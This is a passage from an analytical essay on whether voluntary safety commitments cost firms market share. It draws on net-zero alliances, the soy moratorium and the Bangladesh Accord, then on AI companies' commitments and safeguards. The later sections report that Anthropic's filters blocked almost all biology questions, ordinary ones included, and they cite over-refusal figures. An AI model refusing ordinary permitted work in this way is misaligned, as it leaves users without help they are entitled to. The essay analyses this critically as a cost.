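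These inspections were compulsory, so the study doesn't show what sort of firm volunteers or whether customers reward it for doing so. It is the strongest evidence here on the cost of safety. An inspected firm, like a lone adopter, bore a cost that its rivals temporarily avoided.

However, a sample of 818 workplaces may have been too small to detect a small loss of sales. The inspectors also enforced rules that every employer already had to follow, rather than voluntary standards, and some of the improvements were probably cheap. Employers also save money when fewer of their own workers are hurt, but they save less when they pay for safety in other companies' factories, as clothing brands agreed to do in the Bangladesh Accord.

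### The firms nobody wrote about

CVS and Dick's recovered after giving up sales for safety, so such decisions do not always ruin a firm. But these cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often such decisions end badly.

Suppose 20 firms each give up a profitable product on principle. Ten fail or are bought by a rival, and eight of the ten survivors recover their sales. A business school that looks for examples among today's companies will find that eight out of ten recovered, although the true figure is eight out of 20.

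Cautious firms that failed are hard to find, partly because their caution may have had little to do with their failure. Nash Motors, now much less famous than Volvo, put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, six years before Ford's campaign. A year later, it found that only 1,000 had been used, and dealers reported that customers wanted them taken out. Nash merged with another struggling carmaker in 1954 and its brand disappeared a few years later, but there is no good reason to blame the belts.

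Selection can also make failures overrepresented. Ford's campaign became famous because the industry considered it a failure. Journalists would have had no reason to write about a firm that quietly made its product safer and kept all its customers.

The retailers also chose what to give up. Tobacco brought in 1.6% of CVS's revenue and clashed with its plan to become a health care company. Stack and his team at Dick's weighed the financial risks before they acted, according to TriplePundit. Firms that would have lost a third of their sales presumably made the same calculation and kept the product, so no researcher can observe what would have happened if they had dropped it. The retailers' results may therefore not apply to a firm whose risky product is also its main one. Walmart could give up most of its ammunition business to competitors because it also sold groceries, but a gun shop that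 made the same decision would have had very little left to sell.

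## Why do some voluntary schemes last while others collapse?

A firm that fears losing customers by acting alone can try to get its rivals to adopt the same standard, as the tuna canners did. No firm is at a disadvantage while every competitor takes part. But members of a voluntary scheme can leave, and each departure can make membership more expensive for the rest.

### How one exit can empty a scheme

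Suppose five banks belong to a climate scheme. Membership earns them $1.5 million, $2.3 million, $3 million, $4 million and $6 million a year after compliance costs, mostly because it pleases some of their customers and staff. The scheme also attracts lawsuits and hostile politicians, which cost the members $10 million a year in total, or $2 million each when split equally.

The banks, A to E, are ordered from smallest gain to largest. Bank A loses $0.5 million a year on balance, so it leaves. The other four were better off as members, but they now pay $2.5 million each, which is more than B gains, so B leaves too. The cost rises to $3.3 million each, which drives out C, and then to $5 million, which drives out D. Bank E won't pay $10 million by itself, so the scheme collapses, even though the five banks together gained $6.8 million a year more from it than the attacks cost them. In other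 schemes, members lose more business as firms leave, because each firm that leaves becomes another competitor that ignores the standard.

Bank A could also stay and quietly stop complying, which would save it $1 million a year. The table shows A's yearly result for each choice if the other four banks stay. The audit has a 60% chance of catching a cheat, who then pays a $2 million fine. The exit cost is $0.6 million, which could be a forfeited deposit.

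| Bank A's choice | No audit or penalty | Audit and fine | Audit, fine and exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | −$0.5m | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Stay and cheat | +$0.5m | −$0.7m | −$0.7m |
| Leave | $0 | $0 | −$0.6m |

Without an audit, A does best by cheating. The other banks could save the same $1 million by cheating, so the scheme may keep all its members and achieve nothing. The audit's expected fine of $1.2 million makes cheating unprofitable, but then A leaves and the collapse begins. Adding the exit cost keeps A in the scheme without cheating, and since A has the least to gain from membership, the others stay too. A scare could still destroy the scheme, because an exit cost of $0.6 million would be far too small to keep a bank in if it expected all the others to leave.

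### The net-zero alliances

Three alliances, one each for insurers, banks and asset managers, committed their members to net-zero emissions by 2050. The insurers' alliance broke down first. Munich Re, a founding member, left at the end of March 2023, and its chief executive blamed "material antitrust risks", Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Zurich and Hannover Re soon followed. According to Dyson (2023), Zurich said it wanted to focus its resources on helping customers reach net zero, and Hannover Re gave no reason.

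More insurers left as Republican attorneys general in US states threatened to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Group Targeted by Anti-ESG Campaign Is Being Replaced* (2024). Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose* reported that only 11 of 30 members remained at the end. In April 2024 the United Nations Environment Programme replaced the alliance with a discussion forum.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed, Reuters (2025) reported, and JPMorgan left on 7 January 2025. Canada's largest banks left next, followed by most of the Japanese members. The alliance loosened its membership rules to stay relevant, but large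 European banks with American business also began to worry that US politicians would accuse them of bias against oil. The remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025 (Jessop, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). Its guidance on setting targets is still available, but it no longer operates as a membership scheme.

None of the departing American banks gave an official reason, according to Climate Home. In Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024), an unnamed source said Goldman's main motive was the need to comply with mandatory reporting rules, particularly the European Union's. Currency News' *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) puts more weight on business than on politics, arguing that fossil fuels were still profitable and the banks "didn't need much of a push". This plausibly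 explains why banks never valued the alliance much, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave, because member banks had kept lending to polluters much as other banks did.

Membership could nevertheless have lost the banks some customers. Texas bars its public bodies from many contracts with firms that boycott oil companies, and its attorney general had been reviewing whether alliance members could still underwrite the state's bonds. Such a bank risks losing market share because a customer objects to the standard itself, rather than because a competitor undercuts its prices.

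Investors seem to have stopped expecting the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's pledge to cost its members much. In an event study, *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices. If investors had still thought in 2024 that members would sacrifice profits, the shares of banks that left should have risen.

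The asset managers' initiative has survived by loosening its membership requirements. Vanguard left in December 2022. BlackRock left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its work that month. In October 2025 it stopped requiring members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). It relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 members, compared with about 330 at its peak. The largest American firms stayed out, although T. Rowe Price and Wellington joined through their European and British businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026).

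Leaving did not protect Vanguard from being sued. In 2024, Texas and ten other states sued Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, alleging that the firms' climate activism had reduced coal production and raised energy prices.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium lasted much longer than the net-zero alliances and had a much larger effect. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign and threats of boycotts, the big soy traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. The cutoff date was later moved to July 2008. The signatories bought about 90% of the region's soy, so a farmer who cleared forest after that date had few other buyers.

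Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, report that the agreement reduced deforestation by 35% over its first ten years in areas where soy was likely to expand. They accept that some clearing may have moved to other regions. WWF-Switzerland funded the research, and WWF's Brazilian branch belonged to the group behind the moratorium, so the researchers had an interest in the result. A Brazilian competition institute has argued in court that nobody has proved any environmental effect, according to Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026). Still, direct clearing for soy accounted for nearly a third of the crop's expansion in the Amazon when the agreement began, and it later fell almost to zero.

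The traders don't seem to have suffered commercially. Rausch and colleagues found that the traders increased their presence in the Amazon during the agreement. The area planted with soy more than tripled, because farmers had plenty of land cleared before the cutoff. Farmers in areas covered by the agreement received about the same prices as those in nearby areas outside the agreement. The traders succeeded partly because they had so few competitors outside the agreement to lose business to.

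A tax law ended the soy moratorium, a voluntary no-deforestation pledge in the Brazilian Amazon. On 1 January 2026 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, withdrew tax breaks worth billions of reais from companies whose environmental standards went beyond the law. A week earlier, ABIOVE, the association that represents Cargill, Bunge and other large traders, had given notice that it was leaving the moratorium, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Individual companies could have stayed and paid the extra tax, but Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reported that by July the moratorium's website listed no signatories.

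In the five-bank example, one exit raises the cost of staying for the next bank. Mato Grosso raised that cost for all the traders at once, and they left at about the same time.

On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional, but it also upheld the state laws that penalise companies for joining. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Traders can therefore revive the agreement if they give up the tax breaks, but so far they have shown little sign of wanting to. Foreign governments could change that. In June the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law in support of a 25% tariff on Brazil.

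### How antitrust law limits agreements

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, and a voluntary standard can look like such an agreement. The rating agency Moody's gave the example of insurers that jointly refuse to cover companies in a carbon-intensive industry. With fewer insurers competing for their business, those companies would pay more for cover.

Competition law makes it hard to build an effective scheme. Members need to monitor one another and punish cheats, but the more closely they coordinate, the more they resemble a cartel. The insurers' alliance tried to limit this legal risk by letting each member set its own targets and choose how to meet them. That weakened the commitment and still didn't reassure Munich Re.

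The soy traders did the opposite and shared one monitoring system covering every farm. Rausch and colleagues credit it with much of the moratorium's success. Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, investigated the traders as an alleged cartel and ordered them to stop collecting, storing and sharing information for the moratorium. CADE (2025) upheld that order in September 2025, effective the same day as the Mato Grosso tax law. Rausch and colleagues found no sign of price fixing in what farmers were paid. The signatories had already left the moratorium when CADE closed the case after the Supreme Court's ruling (MLex, *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026).

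Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse for leaving. Of the first three insurers to leave, only Munich Re mentioned it, and British and European authorities were already drafting guidance to make cooperation on climate goals easier. But the companies had some reason for caution, particularly in the United States, where they did a large part of their business.

### When the competition is outside the scheme

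American distillers followed a voluntary industry code that kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. The ban did them little harm while they competed mainly with one another, because each distiller knew its rivals couldn't advertise there either, and all of them saved the money. But brewers and winemakers had never joined, and by the 1990s spirits had been losing ground to beer and wine for years.

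In June 1996 Seagram broke the distillers' voluntary ban on television advertising by running an ad for Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. It argued that the ban put distillers at an unfair disadvantage against beer and wine. President Clinton urged the industry to keep the ban, but the threat of a law was weak because the Supreme Court had struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices in May. In November the distillers' trade association dropped its ban.

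Of these collapses, Seagram's exit best fits the claim that firms can't keep to standards their rivals ignore. Full participation by the distillers hadn't solved the problem, because the rivals that mattered sold beer and wine. It is harder to tell whether the ban had reduced the distillers' market share. By the trade association's count, spirits grew from about 29% of American alcohol revenue in 2000 to about 42% in 2022. But the big broadcast networks went on refusing liquor advertisements for years after 1996, and cocktails came back into fashion, so television advertising can't explain all of the growth.

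### Members who stay and change little

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, has lasted since the late 1980s. The industry needed to repair its reputation after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the United States, the main trade association made the code a condition of membership. A company that rejected it would also have lost the association's lobbying and contacts, which gave members a real reason to stay. But in the early years no outside auditor checked what members did, and the association was reluctant to expel anyone. A company could therefore stay without complying, as bank A does in the first column of the table.

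In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the toxic releases of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with those of other chemical companies. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

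Later estimates are worse on pollution and much better on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. Their companion paper estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. Both results could be true, because companies have more reason to prevent explosions, which wreck their own plants and make the news, than to cut routine emissions, which mostly harm the neighbours. Existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't may also explain part of either result.

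In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. These audits resemble those for ISO 14001, whose record gives little reason to expect a large improvement. In a summary of her work in the EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, Ann Terlaak describes companies with several plants that certified their cleaner ones because this was the cheapest way to satisfy critics. She concludes that ISO 14001 certification neither reliably identifies clean plants nor substantially improves dirty ones.

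### Inspections that members cannot ignore

American nuclear operators built a much stricter scheme. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, spend weeks examining a plant and then grade it. INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. The operators' mutual insurer also takes them into account, so a poorly run plant can pay more for insurance.

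Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety, since all of them must contribute if the damages from one accident exceed that operator's own insurance.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the government stepped in. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and its top executives left. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry after INPO began its work, but the federal regulator had also become stricter, so nobody can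 say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

INPO is a poor test of whether safety standards reduce market share. For most of its early history, its members were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers, who couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier.

Clothing brands compete for the same customers. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Joining was voluntary, but the Accord was legally binding on those that signed. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published the results. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them, and unions could take a brand to arbitration. Unions brought two cases in 2016, and both ended in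 settlements, one for more than $2 million.

About 200 brands joined the Bangladesh Accord. Within five years, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count. Brands and unions have since renewed the agreement several times. But Bangladesh's factory owners and government pushed the Accord's local office out, and a national body that includes the factory owners took over the inspections in 2020.

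The binding terms kept some companies away. Walmart and Gap objected to the legal liability and helped set up a separate scheme, which had weaker obligations and ended in 2018. A strict scheme may therefore lose few members partly because the companies most likely to leave never join.

The Accord was also cheap for the brands. The largest, with billions in sales, paid at most $500,000 a year towards running it, while factory owners paid for much of the repair work. The Accord's survival shows that rivals can cooperate on safety for many years, but most brands could probably have afforded their contributions even if others had dropped out.

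### Comparing five explanations

| Scheme | Outside checks | Cost of cheating or leaving | Members | Governments | Shared reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero alliances | Weak | Low | 30 to 330 | US states attacked members | Weak | Two closed, one returned with softer rules |
| Soy Moratorium | Strong | Boycotts at first, later low | Traders buying 90% of the crop | States withdrew tax breaks | Strong | No signatories left |
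| Distillers' ban | Advertisements are public | Low | A few large companies | Supported the ban but did not enforce it | Moderate | Ended in 1996 |
| Responsible Care | None at first | Loss of trade association membership | Under 200 | Could have tightened the law | Strong | Lasted, with little effect on pollution |
| INPO | Peer inspectors | Dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator | Every US operator | Regulator stood behind it | Very strong | Lasted, with better safety |
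| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Arbitration | About 200 | Bangladesh forced a handover | Strong | Renewed, with safer factories |

**Verification** better explains whether members change their conduct than whether they stay. The soy traders left despite having some of the best monitoring in any industry. The soy agreement, INPO and the Accord all checked actual practices, and all three appear to have changed them. Responsible Care and the banks' alliance relied mostly on members' word, and their members polluted, or lent to polluters, much as before.

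**Sanctions** better explain why some schemes last. In all three that did, a member that left or cheated could expect to lose its lobbying support, its cheap insurance or an arbitration case. A bank that left the net-zero alliance lost little more than the right to use its logo.

Whether a scheme lasted had almost nothing to do with how many members it had. It depended more on whether the members' real competitors had joined. In theory, small groups should hold together more easily because members can watch one another, but the distillers and soy traders were small groups and gave up, while the 200 brands in the Accord did not.

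**The threat of regulation** can hold a scheme together or break it up, depending on what the government wants. Nuclear operators knew the regulator would act if INPO failed. Soy traders and American banks faced officials who wanted them to drop their standards. The Accord is a partial exception because it survived an unfriendly government, but it had to hand over its inspections. Its members were mostly foreign brands, which Bangladesh could not easily punish without driving away its best customers.

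A shared reputation gives rivals a strong reason to cooperate after a disaster. Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Rana Plaza each led to a scheme within a few years. Reputation is less reliable for sustaining that cooperation. Companies can free ride on the industry's improved reputation, and fear of a boycott did not keep the soy traders in their scheme once their tax breaks were at stake.

These are a handful of famous schemes, and several of the explanations often apply to the same scheme, so the comparison can't show how much each one matters. INPO, for example, has every advantage in the table except competition among its members.

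Seagram complained of losing customers to less careful rivals, but few of the other companies that left did. Munich Re cited antitrust law, the soy traders left because of taxes, and most of the American banks said nothing. Public explanations are weak evidence of motive, since a bank has little to gain by announcing that it wants more business from oil companies. But the timing supports the political explanation. The soy traders had kept their agreement through nearly 20 years of competition and gave notice a week before the tax law took effect. The big American banks had belonged to their alliance for years, and all six left within about two months of an election.

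## What have AI companies promised, and what do the promises cost them?

The voluntary schemes that lasted in other industries could usually punish a member that cheated or left. The main safety promises in AI carry no penalties, so a company that makes one may spend heavily on safety or hardly at all, depending largely on exactly what it promised.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

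The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' commitments. Companies promised to have their staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. They would publish reports on what each major new model can and can't safely do, and study harms to society such as bias. No AI company would regard the eighth commitment, to build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, as a sacrifice.

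None of the eight promises requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. Several cover things a company would want anyway. The White House text describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and unreleased weights as "core intellectual property".

Where the July version mentioned particular models, it also applied only to those more powerful than the industry's current frontier. If "current" means the day of release, a company slightly behind the leader could keep launching models without having to report on any of them. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. But Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies, and that some signatories barely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights required almost nothing of them.

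The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further, at least in its written terms. Sixteen companies signed it in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China among the signatories, along with the large American firms. Later additions brought the total to 20, according to Longterm Wiki.

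Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in February 2025, defining which risks it would consider intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce the risks enough. Keeping that promise could be very expensive, since a company might have to abandon a finished product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and until a model reaches one, the company pays only for testing.

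### What the frameworks require

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in 2025. The framework sorted models into safety levels, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 was for models no riskier than other technologies. A model reached level 3 if it could guide an unskilled person through weapons-related work that would otherwise need something like a PhD in virology. Anthropic then had to stop the model from giving that help and protect the model's weights more closely against theft.

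OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Under the version it published in April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels and, if it finds them, plans tighter security and limits on the model's release. Other companies' frameworks mostly tie safeguards to test results in the same way, but they differ in how firmly they commit the company to act, and several have changed since they were first published.

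A framework therefore costs little for a company whose models are weak. The costs rise as the models become more capable and more valuable to sell.

### Six months without Claude

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. The decision came shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Anthropic "arguably had the opportunity" to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. Amodei thinks the decision had "real commercial consequences".

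He gave no sales figure, and nobody can know how many people would have used an early Claude. He was also answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to pick a costly decision as his example. The delay was a real cost, but its size depends on whether a company that starts late can catch up.

Suppose a company's sales would grow tenfold each year. If a six-month delay pushes its whole growth path back by six months, then at any later date its sales will be

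1 / 10^0.5 ≈ 32%

of what they would have been. If customers switch to it as soon as it launches, it loses only the first six months of sales, which are small compared with what comes later. So the same delay could cost a company two-thirds of its business or almost none of it. Amodei's account can't settle which was closer to the truth for Claude. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to postpone training its next model.

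Anthropic's delay did little for early customers, who would probably have preferred an imperfect product sooner. It mainly protected people who weren't customers, and only if it also slowed other companies, but OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

### Running the filters

AI companies use classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and replies, to stop their main models from helping with dangerous tasks. The classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests.

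Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the safety filters the company described in early 2025 increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to 19 extra refusals. The newer version adds only about 1% to computing costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

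If computing made up 40% of what a customer pays, passing on the full cost of the early filters would have raised the price by about 9.5%, enough to send some buyers to a rival. With the newer filters, the increase would be 0.4%, which few would notice. Porter and van der Linde predicted this sort of saving, although the newer filters still cost more than having none.

Although the filters came to use less computing, they didn't interrupt users less often, because Anthropic's later models were more dangerous and it set the filters to block more. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public. The model's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a filter detects such a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude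 Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the filters were right to stop, and Anthropic doesn't give the share that were harmless or say how much computing these wider filters use.

### When safeguards get in the customer's way

In 2025 Amodei expected to block only a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" and to do so "without compromising their commercial viability". But Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health and schoolwork.

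Anthropic knew its biology filters would annoy some customers, but it accepted this so that it could sell to the rest sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but Anthropic conceded that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

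In the two-firm example, w is the value of the standard to the buyer. For Fable's filters, w is large and negative for a drug company and about zero for a programmer who never triggers them. An average over all customers could therefore show little harm even if Anthropic lost most of its customers in one profession.

Cybersecurity customers met similar limits. At the end of August Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with which some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the new filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. OpenAI likewise warned that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Each company loses fewer customers over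 these interruptions when its main rivals interrupt their customers too.

Anthropic also sells Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to customers it has approved. Since November 2026, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, so comparing their prices doesn't show how much customers would pay to avoid the filters.

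Some limits on access to models were not voluntary. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them because of a US government export-control order. Any sales it lost because of the suspension were not a cost of its own promises.

**Data retention.** Anthropic also began to keep all prompts and replies on its strongest models for at least 30 days. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into many innocent-looking steps, perhaps across several accounts. Finding the pattern requires stored data. But many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, and they could not use the strongest models on those terms.

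Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. Anthropic describes the problem more mildly in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, saying that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to use models with data retention. Neither source estimates the lost sales, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its filing to investors.

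In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic changed its approach within weeks. It worked with more than 100 customers to design a system in which the data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own staff review anything suspicious. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own cloud storage pay for that storage.

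"Drops" in Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the rules in force in November 2026, still makes 30 days the default and offers eligible customers a temporary exemption until the new system is ready. But a safeguard that looked like a fixed burden in June had become much less burdensome for customers by September, and pressure from customers and a competitor probably helped. Competition can push a company to find an easier safeguard as well as to abandon one.

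### A model that knows less

A company can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. Suppose a company removes everything about cyberattacks and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%.

A ten-point drop in the model's score, from 90% to 80%, doubles its failure rate. A security firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in its clients' systems would care about that. But if the AI company's previous model scored only 30%, an existing customer who upgrades still gets a model that is far better at hacking. The customer would notice the loss only by comparing the new model with a rival's model of the same generation, or with the version the company chose not to release.

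Leaving hacking material out of training makes most sense for a company that publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the company's filters, but adding knowledge the model never learned is harder. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it can leave the knowledge in and sell it to approved customers. A company that publishes its weights can't choose who gets the knowledge, so every user gets a model that is worse at hacking.

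### Staff and computing

Safety work also takes researchers and computer chips that could have gone into better products. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks, but he didn't give a percentage.

He has been more specific about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic had a team working on it from early on, although he says the work had no commercial value for about the first four years. The company published the results, so rivals could use research they had not paid for.

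In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose and publish the totals. In one sample disclosure, which uses invented figures to show the format, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing. They devote a whole supplement to what counts as capabilities research, which suggests how easily a company could inflate its safety budget. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks and also improves the product.

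### Who benefits from the spending

A company may recover the cost of a safeguard that its customers want. Testing that catches a model's mistakes is ordinary quality control. Protecting model weights keeps a thief from misusing the model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Data retention also partly serves customers, since Anthropic says it helps detect criminals using a customer's stolen login. Blocking certain biology questions is more like paying coffee farmers a minimum price, because nearly all the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

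| Cost | What is known | Source of the figure | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back the first Claude | About six months; lost sales unknown | Chief executive's estimate | Outsiders |
| Running misuse filters | 23.7% more computing at first, later about 1%; unknown for Fable | Published by the company | Mostly outsiders |
| Blocked requests | Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions; harmless share unknown | Published by the company | Mostly outsiders |
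| Keeping data for 30 days | Rule is public; lost sales unknown | No figure | Outsiders and some customers |
| Protecting model weights | Spending unknown | No figure | The company and outsiders |
| Safety research | "A substantial fraction" of effort | Chief executive's estimate | Customers and outsiders |

The best figures are for the costs that are easiest to measure, and some of those are now small. There are no figures for the potentially large ones, such as customers lost during a delay. Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he doesn't give an amount. The company seems keener to look normal to investors. Mowshowitz, who read its filing closely, thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Outsiders should probably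 discount both accounts a little.

Amodei also describes a hiring benefit that would offset some of the cost. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can benefit from a safeguard even when customers don't care about it. The advantage would fade as rivals copied the practice, but those rivals would then bear its cost too.

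## Does competition in AI punish caution more than other markets do?

AI companies have already made some of their safeguards cheap, but even a small handicap could lose a company a lot of market share in an unusually harsh market. People who think AI is such a market give four main reasons.

Buyers may switch quickly, because a business that reaches several models through similar software can move its work to a better one without replacing any machinery. In the two-firm example, if buyers were four times as sensitive to price, a firm that charged $1 more for an identical product would keep 12% of the market instead of 38%. A slightly worse model could have the same effect as a higher price.

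A lead may also compound in AI because companies use their models to help build the next ones, whereas a coffee roaster that sells more this year doesn't become much better at roasting next year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

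The worst harms fall largely on outsiders. For example, someone who dies in an attack planned with a model's help was probably not the company's customer. Askell and colleagues add that a very large harm could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay, so the company may give too little weight to the disasters that matter most.

Rivals abroad may also ignore any norm that American companies follow. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Some people conclude that a country should avoid voluntary constraints on its own AI development, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and argues against. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes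 instead that America needs a deal with China, because its lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. Foreign competition also depends partly on how fast American companies move, since a company that copies or steals from their models has less to take when they slow down.

### Racing to the precipice

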